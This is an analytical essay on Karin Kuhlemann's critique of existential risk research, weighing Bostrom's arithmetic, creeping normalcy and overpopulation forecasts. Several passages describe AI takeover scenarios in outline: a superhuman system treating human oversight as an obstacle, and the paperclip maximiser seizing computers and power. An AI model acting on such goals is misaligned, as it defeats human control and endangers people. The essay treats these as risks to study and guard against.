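# Sexy and Unsexy Catastrophic Risks: Karin Kuhlemann's Critique of Existential Risk Research

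## The paper and the ranking of risks it disputes

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population ethicist, introduced the distinction between sexy and unsexy catastrophic risks in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018). A sexy risk strikes suddenly and comes with a story about technology, as a hostile takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) would. An unsexy risk builds up slowly from ordinary human behaviour. Kuhlemann argues that researchers pay too much attention to sexy risks and too little to unsexy ones, above all human overpopulation.

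Many people in existential risk studies, the research field concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, start from a ranking that puts preventing human extinction first and treats every smaller catastrophe as a much smaller problem. Kuhlemann disputes this ranking. Whether she is right to doubt it depends partly on simple arithmetic, but much more on the numbers that go into it.

Kuhlemann was a doctoral candidate at University College London when the paper appeared. An interviewer for the podcast Physical Attraction introduced her as a practising lawyer in public, financial services and regulatory law. According to her HuffPost contributor page, *Karin Kuhlemann*, her dissertation examined the human right to procreate and how far policies to discourage births may legitimately go. She was already concerned about overpopulation, having been a trustee of Population Matters, a British charity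 that campaigns on population growth. She also advised ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a sudden global disaster, the kind of risk her paper calls "sexy".

Kuhlemann first presented the argument on 7 and 8 September 2017, at a Gothenburg workshop that opened a two-month research programme on existential risk. Anders Sandberg (2017), the programme's scientific leader, later posted a list of the talks, which gives hers the subtitle "Why certain catastrophic risks are sexier than others". She then presented the typology at the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk on 17 and 18 April 2018. The paper went online on 29 November 2018 and came out on 11 March 2019 in *Existential risk to humanity*, a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) explained in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* that the issue's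 ten papers grew out of the Gothenburg seminars.

Kuhlemann's criticism came from inside existential risk research and appeared in a journal issue with other work from the field. Three of the other papers in the issue deal specifically with AI. In their *Guest editorial* (2019), Häggström and Rhodes conceded that many of the scenarios in the collection have a "sometimes science fiction-like character" and recommended Kuhlemann's paper as an antidote.

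### Two kinds of risk

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and stranger cases such as a permanent global dystopia.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 literature review, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it has no single precise definition but generally means a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 820 million people. The 1918 influenza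 pandemic, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, meets the first threshold but not the second.

Every existential catastrophe is also a global catastrophe. The argument is about how far below extinction to rank the global catastrophes that humanity would survive.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom ranks other catastrophes very far below existential ones, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sets out his case. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for a century. Then 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ people could still live. Extinction would prevent all of those lives. If a measure lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, it will almost certainly make no difference. But its expected value, meaning the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance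 of getting it, is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives.

A measure that is certain to avert a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the 8.2 billion people now alive saves 8.2 × 10⁸ lives, about eight times as many as the measure in Bostrom's example. A measure against extinction is worth more only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 8.2 × 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or about 8 in 100 million.

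That is still a minute amount, and the comparison favours the smaller catastrophe, since real policies seldom avert anything for certain. If both measures lower the probability of their respective disasters by the same amount, the extinction measure is worth about 12 million times as much. But nobody can distinguish a cut of 8 in 100 million from no cut at all. Vaccination and family planning programmes have some effects that show up in statistics, whereas a slight reduction in the risk of extinction does not, so supporters of a programme to reduce that risk have to argue for its effect from theory.

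The comparison depends almost entirely on the figure of 10¹⁶, which assumes total utilitarianism, the ethical view that adds up all welfare and counts it equally whenever it occurs. If only people who already exist matter, extinction means the loss of 8.2 billion lives, just ten times the toll of the smaller catastrophe, and the extinction measure must cut the risk by more than ten percentage points to be the better choice. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong et al., 2019), which Kuhlemann wrote with thirteen others, examines such dependencies in the same issue of *Foresight*. They use total utilitarianism only as an illustration and add in a note that some of them, whom they don't name, reject it. They point out that even someone who accepts it might reasonably give priority to preventing extinction, preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, speeding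 up technological progress, settling space, or improving the welfare of people in the near term. The last of these would be right if nothing done now has a predictable effect on the far future.

The figure also depends on facts about the future that nobody knows. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that common calculations inflate the value of reducing existential risk because they use cumulative risk over the whole future instead of risk in a given period, ignore the background risk from other sources, and neglect how population changes over time. Thorstad finds that correcting these mistakes lowers the value enough that the case for putting existential risk first may fail.

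The billion years in Bostrom's own calculation is ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about 2 in a million per century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. If that were a risk of extinction and every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect only about five more centuries after surviving this one. At ten billion lives a century, plus everyone now alive, extinction today would mean the loss of about 58 billion lives. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk, applied to this century, would then save about 600 lives in expectation instead of the hundred million in his original calculation, and the break-even point against the smaller catastrophe would rise to about 1.4 percentage points.

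A defender of the ranking can answer that the danger will not stay this high. If humanity survives the next century or two and then becomes very safe, most of the 10¹⁶ counts in the sum again. This may be true, but the ranking then depends on a forecast about the safety of the distant future, and it's hard to see what evidence could settle that forecast now.

### Kuhlemann's doubt and the best reply to it

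In the abstract, Kuhlemann says the paper starts from the cognitive biases that affect thinking about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) and then questions "whether existential risks really are dramatically more pressing than other GCRs". She then proposes that many of the risks people regard as existential are sexy, and that complexity, bias and "a hubris-laden failure of imagination" lead people to neglect the rest.

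The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute that organised the 2018 conference, published a slightly blunter summary of her talk there. According to the summary, sexy risks get more resources and air time, this difference in response is not necessarily rational, and unsexy risks "may be far more urgent than some or all sexy risks". Häggström and Rhodes similarly read the paper as a warning that drama can distract people from gradual emergencies already under way.

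Kuhlemann's first claim is that some slow catastrophes have already begun, while a hostile AI takeover or a large asteroid strike may never happen. The second is that if people favour existential risks because they are vivid and tidy, this preference is poor evidence that those risks deserve priority.

Neither claim undermines Bostrom's multiplication. There can be good reasons to study asteroids even if some people study them for bad ones, and the slowness of another disaster doesn't change the 10¹⁶ lives in his calculation. But bias could distort the ranking through the probabilities. For unprecedented events, these come largely from the judgement of the people who find the events interesting, and that judgement may favour dramatic stories.

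The best reply to Kuhlemann is that extinction is permanent. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose writing motivated much of the modern existential risk movement according to the Hear This Idea interview *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and everything their descendants might do over millions of years depends on that 1 per cent surviving. By the same reasoning, a slow catastrophe that leaves most people alive is terrible but probably temporary.

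One can try to resist this by denying that it matters whether future people ever exist. Hilary Greaves argues in her talk *Extinction Risk and Population Ethics* that the moral theory needed to support this denial is intuitive at first but ultimately incoherent. She adds that if it is important that future people exist, it becomes much harder to argue for a smaller population in any of the usual ways, which is awkward for Kuhlemann.

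I would not claim on behalf of either side that this settles the matter, and the Gothenburg seminars certainly did not.

Sandberg listed among their main themes a challenge to the "pronatalist/maximiser assumptions" behind some of the motivation for reducing existential risk, and the idea that people with more modest hopes for the future also have reason to prevent extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk in terms of lost future value already carries utilitarian assumptions. Extinction would be worse than other catastrophes because it is permanent, but Kuhlemann's word was "pressing". A worse outcome can be less pressing if it is unlikely enough, or if people can do little about it yet.

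### Slow harms as risk factors

Ord takes a position between the two. In *The Precipice* he keeps extinction and permanent collapse at the top, but he also counts "risk factors", which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one themselves. A war between great powers, for example, would probably leave survivors, but it could push states to build more dangerous weapons and stop them from cooperating against other threats.

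Risk factors can change the calculation a great deal. Suppose that the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, because weakened governments handle the next emergency badly. On Bostrom's figures, the expected loss from this added risk is 10¹⁰ lives, twelve times the direct death toll. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's argument could therefore still decide to work on a slow harm first. That decision would fit Kuhlemann's priorities, but the 820 million deaths would have little influence on it.

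Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to risk research for forecasters and effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited resources), gives a hypothetical case that the usual labels don't fit well. Climate change, inequality and misinformation drive a group of terrorists to engineer several pathogens and release them at airports, and humanity dies out largely because dysfunctional governments fail to respond. Cooke asks whether this would count as extinction from synthetic biology. He reports that many researchers would rather ask how much each factor contributes to the overall risk of extinction than whether it is an extinction risk.

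The evidence on direct causes favours the defenders of the ranking. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C, which makes the most extreme scenarios less probable. Some are still possible, however, and Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, cloud cover breaks up at a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,300 parts per million, which adds another 8 °C. Ecological decline such as pollution, soil erosion and deforestation may leave civilisation considerably less resilient, but ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it implausible that such decline would directly cause full extinction.

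ÓhÉigeartaigh describes loss of control over a system with superhuman planning ability as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. In this scenario, a system whose goals differ from human ones might treat human oversight as an obstacle, then alter the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. Ord puts the risk from such AI at one in ten over the coming century, more than half of his total of one in six. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent probability to human extinction or something equally bad.

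The wording of the question caused the large spread in that last result. ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledges that estimates for unprecedented events involve guesswork, and Kuhlemann's worry about bias applies more strongly to them than to estimates of warming, which are based on measurements. That worry doesn't tell us whether to raise or lower these estimates, since researchers can also underrate a danger they have never seen. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects a civilisation that deals with climate change and ecological decline to cope better with whatever comes next, but gives no figure for how much these slow harms add to the risk of extinction. Without one, we cannot use Ord's approach to rank them.

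## How the distinction works and why unsexy risks are said to be neglected

If researchers favour certain catastrophes for bad reasons, those catastrophes should have something in common besides the danger they pose. Kuhlemann proposes that sexy risks share three features and that unsexy risks have the opposite ones. Cooke's summary gives these examples of sexy risks: a hostile takeover by artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), an asteroid strike and a pandemic.

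### The three contrasts

Each of these examples clearly belongs to established university disciplines. Astronomers study asteroids, epidemiologists, pathologists and doctors study pandemics, and computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers study an AGI takeover. Cooke calls this feature "epistemic neatness". Unsexy risks are messy because understanding them takes many disciplines at once, and no existing institution handles such problems. For example, a soil scientist can measure how fast topsoil is washing away, but needs economists to explain why farmers let it happen and political scientists to explain what hunger would do to a weak state.

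Neatness seems to mean that people know which experts to ask. It can't mean that a single discipline is enough, since the AGI example requires three largely unrelated ones.

Sexy risks also take shape fast, within hours or at most a few years, and everyone can tell that something terrible has happened. Unsexy risks build up as people gradually damage collective goods, such as a stable climate or fertile soil, that everyone uses but no one in particular has to look after. Much of this damage is latent, meaning it exists for years before anyone suffers from it.

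The remaining difference is in what causes the danger and what could stop it. In a sexy risk, advanced technology is the cause, the only solution, or both. Cooke finds the same flattering film plot in stories where humanity suffers like Prometheus for discovering too much and stories where an invention saves everybody. Unsexy risks come mainly from behaviour and attitudes, so preventing or even softening them may take radical social change. A government can pay engineers to deflect an asteroid, but reducing a risk that comes from what people eat, how they travel or how many children they have means asking voters to live differently.

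### Complexity

Complexity, which appears in the title of Kuhlemann's paper, is linked to the lack of a disciplinary home. Cooke reports that messy risks are difficult to study, communicate and fund, and these difficulties probably reinforce each other. When a danger has many interacting causes, researchers have no single quantity to measure, so they can't put a convincing number on it or explain it in a sentence. Funders then prefer proposals with a clear question and a recognised expert, and the messy problem stays poorly understood for lack of money.

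People may also relabel unsexy risks. In its summary of Kuhlemann's 2018 talk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says these risks end up neglected, played down or "re-characterised as something else". Failing harvests, for instance, can become a question of farm subsidies, which people then work on without treating the failures as part of a global catastrophe.

More research funding might not end this cycle of neglect. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper from the United Nations' disaster risk office (UNDRR), argues that risk assessment has moved towards ever greater precision and that this approach doesn't suit global systemic risks. It suggests using a variation of the precautionary principle (acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete) or setting non-negotiable limits.

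Still, difficulty of measurement doesn't always deter people. Governments fund climate models even though they are enormously complicated. AI risk became a research field even though estimates such as Ord's one in ten rest on judgement. People may be drawn to risks that make an easy story to tell, whether or not they are easy to study.

### Creeping normalcy

The geographer Jared Diamond popularised the phrase "creeping normalcy" in his 2005 book *Collapse*. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, he credits it to politicians, who use it for slow trends hidden by noisy fluctuations. If each year is only slightly worse than the one before, people's idea of a normal year gets slightly worse too, and decades may pass before someone realises how much better things used to be.

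Diamond's main modern example is global warming, which is hard to notice because temperatures vary so much from year to year. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last, and the next four degrees cooler. Diamond contrasts these swings with an imaginary climate that warms by exactly 0.17 degrees every year. Even at that rate, which is much faster than the real one, warming would take about 18 years to match a single three-degree swing. Medieval Greenlanders had the same trouble noticing that their climate was getting colder, as did the Maya of Yucatán when theirs was getting drier.

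Specialists with records to consult can also make this mistake. According to Edge's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Daniel Pauly described in 1995 how each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the baseline, and the next generation starts from a lower one. If a stock shrinks by a fifth during each of four successive careers, nearly 60 per cent of the fish will be gone, although no scientist will have seen the stock shrink by more than a fifth.

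This is the best supported of Kuhlemann's causes, and it applies to slow risks by definition, because nobody has time to get used to an asteroid strike. But it explains only why people fail to notice a problem. Diamond thinks the most common failure may come later, when a society has noticed a problem but doesn't try to solve it, often because people's interests conflict. A few people make large, certain and immediate profits from the damage, while everyone else loses a little, at some uncertain time, and has no strong reason to resist. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers because no state law made them clean up. After the state passed such a law, companies extracted the ore and then declared bankruptcy, leaving the public with billions of dollars in costs.

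Nobody in that story misjudged a baseline. If most slow catastrophes resemble it, better thinking about risk would do little against them, and Kuhlemann's explanation overstates the role of psychology relative to money.

### Conceit and the other biases

Kuhlemann uses "conceit" to mean an overconfidence that stops people from imagining that human success could itself be the danger. She describes it most fully in a HuffPost UK essay, *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes*. There she sets out the "humans are exceptional" narrative, a story people like to tell about themselves in which ingenuity can fix every problem and work around almost any shortage of resources. The story can include catastrophes, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth or humanity being clever enough to build an AI that it can't control. Kuhlemann calls the story exciting and flattering "even if it could all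 end with a bang".

She contrasts this with a "humans are still animals" perspective, in which the human population is growing much as any mammal population grows without predators. In this account, the trouble comes from things people count as achievements, not from a villain or an invention.

Success can hide harm, as when rising crop yields mask soil erosion. Kuhlemann cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that erosion removes 0.3 per cent of crop yields each year, which comes to about 10 per cent by 2050. If better seed and fertiliser meanwhile raise yields by 1 per cent a year, the farmer sees a gain of about 0.7 per cent every year and never a loss, even though the soil is getting worse and the harvest depends more and more on the next improvement. Kuhlemann compares this to someone who has £1,000 to last a month and lives well for a weekend by spending it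 all.

The comparison illustrates that present comfort is poor evidence of safety. It can't establish that resources are running out, because the productivity of land can change, unlike a month's budget. Establishing that resources are running out requires evidence about soils, water and crops.

In her abstract, Kuhlemann blames cognitive biases without naming any. She is more specific in the HuffPost essay, where she writes that people struggle to think about the future, weigh probabilities and estimate payoffs. They also find it hard to care about those they can't see or identify, such as people far away or not yet born. Most, she adds, have lost sight of how much they depend on natural systems. She calls the combined result, an inability to face the possibility that the human story ends badly, "apocalyptic blindness", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Günther Anders.

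But these weaknesses should affect sexy risks too. The victims of a future AI takeover are also unseen, and many are unborn. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) uses psychological biases to explain why people ignore asteroids, pandemics and AI, among other dangers, as well as climate change. One such bias is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records six speakers who argue that people have no gut feeling for the danger of AI, and that complacency grows because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

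A bias can explain a difference in attention only if it affects one kind of risk more strongly than the other. Availability bias might do so, since films have made a robot uprising easier to picture than nitrogen leaching out of a field. But CSER's essay *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* suggests that sensational science stories and Hollywood disasters may make it harder to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. Films may therefore draw an audience's attention to AI takeover but also lead that audience to dismiss it as fiction.

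### Five cases

The table below scores five cases on the three contrasts, with one point for a sexy feature, half a point where the case is mixed and none for an unsexy feature. The scores are illustrative and not Kuhlemann's.

| Case | Disciplinary home | Onset | Technology or behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Computer science, neuroscience, philosophy (1) | Hours to a few years (1) | Technology is the cause (1) | 3 |
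| Asteroid strike | Astronomy (1) | Hours (1) | Nature is the cause, technology the only way to stop it (1) | 3 |
| Natural pandemic | Epidemiology, pathology, medicine (1) | Weeks to a few years (1) | Vaccines help, and so does behaviour (½) | 2½ |
| Climate change | A large science, but no single owner of the response (½) | Decades (0) | Behaviour drives it, through machines (½) | 1 |
| Soil or biodiversity loss | Specialists study parts of it (½) | Decades (0) | Mainly land use and demand (0) | ½ |

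The risks fall in the order Kuhlemann's argument requires, with a wide gap between pandemics and climate change. But only speed of onset separates the two groups cleanly. The entries in the other columns depend a good deal on how one describes each case.

An asteroid impact gets its point for technology only because the solution is technological, since no human invention sends asteroids towards the Earth. Climate change could receive a full point on similar grounds, because engines and power stations produce much of the warming and many of the proposed remedies are machines. One can defend its lower score on the grounds that changing human behaviour would do a lot for the climate but nothing to stop an asteroid.

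Climate change also has large institutions, even though it is a slow problem that crosses disciplines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the research since 1988, governments negotiate every year under a UN convention, and many countries have a ministry for the subject. Kuhlemann could answer that these institutions have not stopped emissions, but then "neglect" means that people do too little about a risk, which is a different complaint from saying that they don't study it.

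The facts may better fit a narrower claim, that people neglect the extreme outcomes of familiar problems rather than the problems themselves. The 2000 paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* observed that many people, though not enough, appreciated the serious costs of global warming, but hardly anyone seemed to have considered the small risk of a truly catastrophic change. It made a similar point about biodiversity: its loss received some attention, but the cost of the risk that the global ecosystem might collapse was "generally neglected". On this view, neither the experts on a familiar problem nor the people who study extinction pay much attention to its extreme outcomes.

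Conversely, pandemics score high on sexiness in Kuhlemann's sense, but that was evidently not enough to get the US ready for one. Pielke argues in *Catastrophes of the 21st Century* that US presidents and academics paid pandemics too little attention before COVID-19.

Disaster researchers would object to how the table describes every case. Cooke explains that they treat risk as the product of a hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability, and their ability to cope and respond. An asteroid is only the hazard. Whether its impact could kill everyone depends on food stores, trade and governments, which are as messy as anything in the bottom row. Cooke mentions *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, in which Liu, Lauta and Maas list "existential vulnerabilities" such as the lack of effective governing institutions.

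Cooke applies the same analysis to AI takeover. Nobody is exposed to a hostile AGI until somebody builds one, so Cooke asks which steps lead to that point and where people could intervene. The answers would involve competition between companies, investors' hopes and regulators' habits, all of which are matters of behaviour and attitude. Cooke also remarks that "threats" might have been a better word than "risks" for what Kuhlemann classifies. Her categories seem to fit dangers as people usually talk about them, with most of the social causes left out.

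### Do the three features belong together?

A risk can have or lack each of three features, which gives eight combinations. Kuhlemann's two labels cover the risks that have all three features and those that have none, but some risks fall among the other six combinations. A financial crash strikes within days and has its own field of study, but behaviour drives it. Antibiotic resistance belongs to medicine and has a technological cause and cure, but it builds up over decades.

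There is some reason to expect the features to occur together, since a single physical cause can act quickly and gives one group of experts something definite to study, while many small causes take time and cross academic boundaries. But if the features only tend to occur together, Kuhlemann needs to say which of them attracts attention. It may be suddenness alone. Comparing risks that differ in a single feature, such as a financial crash and an asteroid strike, could test this, and risks that combine sexy and unsexy features are the most useful for such comparisons.

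It is also unclear whether "sexy" describes a risk or the people looking at it. How fast an asteroid kills depends on the asteroid, but whether a danger falls within an established academic discipline depends on universities and changes when they found new departments, and whether a story about it is flattering depends on the audience.

*What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, finds that groups of experts with different backgrounds sometimes concentrate on quite different kinds of events. An agriculture ministry deals with soil loss routinely and would find hostile AGI an eccentric topic. Kuhlemann's claim is more plausible as a claim about existential risk researchers and the journalists who report on them than as one about human attention in general.

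Explaining a concern by the psychology of those who hold it is risky, because both sides can do so regardless of how serious the danger is. *Why They Disagree* records speakers who attribute calm about AI to denial, as well as arguments that public fear of AI is culturally conditioned and that talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety.

### AI on both sides of the line

AI takeover is Kuhlemann's typical example of a sexy risk, but AI could also cause harm slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" route to catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, without citing Kuhlemann. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system with the wrong goals abruptly causes an existential catastrophe. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over computers, factories and power supplies because they help it make more.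 Each gain makes it more capable and harder to stop.

On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to recover, until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and to individually minor emissions adding up to climate change.

In a scenario set in 2040, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has weakened democratic institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots follow, governments that nobody trusts fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts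 grow into larger wars.

By the scoring used above, this route gets the full point for technology but only a small part of the other two. The damage builds up over years, although the final collapse is quick, and it involves economics, politics and military affairs as much as computer science. The same technology can therefore be sexy or unsexy depending on the route, which suggests that the labels apply to particular scenarios rather than to "AI risk" as a whole.

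Kasirzadeh also quotes a passage in which Ord reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and leaves out a series of events that do great harm only when added together. Anyone who adopts that usage excludes slow catastrophes before comparing any probabilities. This supports Kuhlemann's suspicion about the field rather well, without assuming vanity or bias.

Whether the accumulative route leads to an existential catastrophe is less certain. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. The 2040 scenario is also a thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh hopes others will test with computer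 simulations.

Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kuhlemann gives a similar reason for the neglect of unsexy risks. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. To guard against a decisive takeover, Kasirzadeh instead recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation.

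AI companies currently focus on the dangers that are easier to define. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six broad types of risk and notes that leading AI companies typically base their capability assessments on three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and sudden loss of control. A company can test one model for the skills that a sudden takeover would require, but it has no comparable test for harm that many companies' systems do together over fifteen years.

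## Overpopulation as the main example

Kuhlemann's main example of slow, accumulating harm is human overpopulation, which she calls "the most unsexy and pervasive of all GCRs" in the abstract of her paper. Cooke reports that the vast majority of scholars of global catastrophic risk don't take the idea seriously. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) is an exception, with a chapter on population size alongside chapters on nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

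Several features of overpopulation help explain why Kuhlemann considers it unsexy. Studying it takes demographers, soil scientists, hydrologists, economists and moral philosophers. It has no starting date. Humanity reached its first billion around 1804 and its second by 1927, and has added about 80 million people a year since the late 1970s. Overpopulation comes from people having children and living ordinary lives. In her HuffPost UK essay, Kuhlemann writes that people could avoid the danger through "an ethos of reproductive restraint" rather than complicated technology. Contraception is also a technology, but it is old and inexpensive, and it works only if people want to use it.

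### A pattern of risking

The paper ends by tentatively describing overpopulation as "a pattern of risking". Disaster researchers use "hazard" to mean an event that strikes people, so a population of 8.2 billion does not qualify. In a companion article, "Any size population will do?", Kuhlemann (2018) argues that population growth worsens climate change, soil degradation, overfishing and water scarcity, and exposes more people to them. It also leaves people fewer ways to cope, because those whose land fails have fewer places to go.

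People also impose risks, usually on others. Kuhlemann's dissertation pays particular attention to "the normative implications of risking", according to her HuffPost profile. In the companion article, she argues that accepting a large risk is reckless unless an even greater benefit justifies it, and that reluctance to change one's habits does not count as such a benefit. On this view, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the other people on the road. Kuhlemann concedes that things may turn out all right for humanity, but denies that this would excuse taking the risk.

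This description makes her claim harder to test. Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but a pattern of behaviour has no comparable probability. If the deaths come through famine, heat and water shortage, a list that includes both those dangers and overpopulation counts the same deaths twice. Overpopulation then looks similar to one of Ord's risk factors. The moral argument also depends on probability, since sober drivers put others at risk too and few people consider them reckless.

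### Why a stable population is not enough

The companion article argues that slower growth does not by itself solve the problem. Environmental impact depends on how many people there are and what they consume, whatever the growth rate. Growth of 2 per cent on 3.5 billion people adds 70 million a year, and so does growth of 1 per cent on 7 billion. A population can also stop growing at a size that is far too large.

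Kuhlemann compares humanity to someone who lives off a bank account of unknown size and withdraws more than the interest. If the account starts with £100,000 and pays 4 per cent, and the owner takes out £6,000 a year, the money lasts 28 years. After 14 years, the owner can withdraw only about £2,500 a year without shrinking the account further, down from £4,000 at the start, even though the remaining balance of about £63,000 may look reassuring. Stabilising the population is equivalent to holding withdrawals steady at £6,000, which still empties the account.

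This is a better comparison than her example of spending a month's budget in a weekend, because it allows for resources that renew themselves. To show that humanity uses resources faster than they renew, Kuhlemann says that about 30 per cent of fisheries are overfished and a further 60 per cent "fully fished", and that 1.4 billion people live where groundwater is drawn down faster than it refills. A fully fished stock is at its sustainable limit, not beyond it, so the fisheries figures are less damning than they sound, and less serious than the groundwater figure.

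Kuhlemann concludes from such evidence that 7 billion people were already too many, and that the aim should be to reverse population growth. She proposes a one-child family as the social ideal, better access to contraception, and open discussion of family size by scientists and politicians. She thinks they avoid the subject because it is taboo. She also thinks television and radio dramas can change how many children people want. She says educating girls and reducing poverty are matters of justice, but that neither reliably lowers birth rates far or fast enough.

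Kuhlemann goes further in her doctoral thesis, *The right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies*, arguing that the right to have children is much narrower than people commonly assume, and that respect for fundamental rights requires "appropriate anti-natalist policies", which discourage births.

### Newer population forecasts

In 2018 Kuhlemann expected the world's population to reach about 11 billion towards the end of the century and to keep growing after that, "with no end in sight". The UN's 2024 projection instead has it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN policy. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The projection for 2100 is about 700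 million lower than the one the UN published in 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

Even that may be too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, the decline starts later, in the early 2060s, according to Buchholz (2026) in *Global population growth is slowing*.

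The disagreement is mostly about births. The UN put global fertility at 2.3 children per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that by 2026 it had fallen to about 2.2 or lower, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself. They find a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any, according to a Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

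Kuhlemann's forecast has held up poorly, as has her warning that slower declines in fertility could produce 16 billion people by 2100. Her claim about the current population doesn't depend on either. But even without the campaign she called for, most of the world is moving toward the sub-replacement fertility she wanted people to embrace, which makes the campaign less urgent.

### Numbers or consumption?

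The ecological footprint is the best-known measure of whether humanity uses more than the Earth can renew. It is the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what people use and to absorb their carbon dioxide. In 2025 Global Footprint Network, which publishes the figures, put humanity's footprint at about 1.8 Earths. The overshoot would disappear if the population fell from 8.2 billion to about 4.6 billion (8.2 ÷ 1.8) and the average footprint stayed the same, if the population stayed the same and the average footprint fell by 44 per cent, or if both fell by just over a quarter.

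| Population | Earths used at today's average footprint | Cut in average footprint needed to reach one Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 billion | 1.0 | None |
| 8.2 billion (2024) | 1.8 | 44% |
| 9 billion (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak) | 2.0 | 49% |
| 10.3 billion (UN peak) | 2.3 | 56% |
| 11 billion (Kuhlemann's 2018 figure) | 2.4 | 59% |

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the problem is population size or consumption. It does show that the gap of 1.3 billion people between the UN's projected peak and the lower one changes the necessary cut by only seven percentage points.

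The ecological footprint has well-known faults. About 60 per cent of it is carbon dioxide, measured as the area of forest needed to absorb it. Without carbon, humanity uses about 0.7 Earths and there is no overshoot. Critics therefore say that the headline figure is mostly an indirect measure of emissions, which cleaner energy could reduce without any change in population. In other respects the footprint is too lenient. It counts whatever farmers currently harvest as within the cropland's capacity, so eroding soil and falling water tables don't show up until yields drop. It also reveals very little about wildlife.

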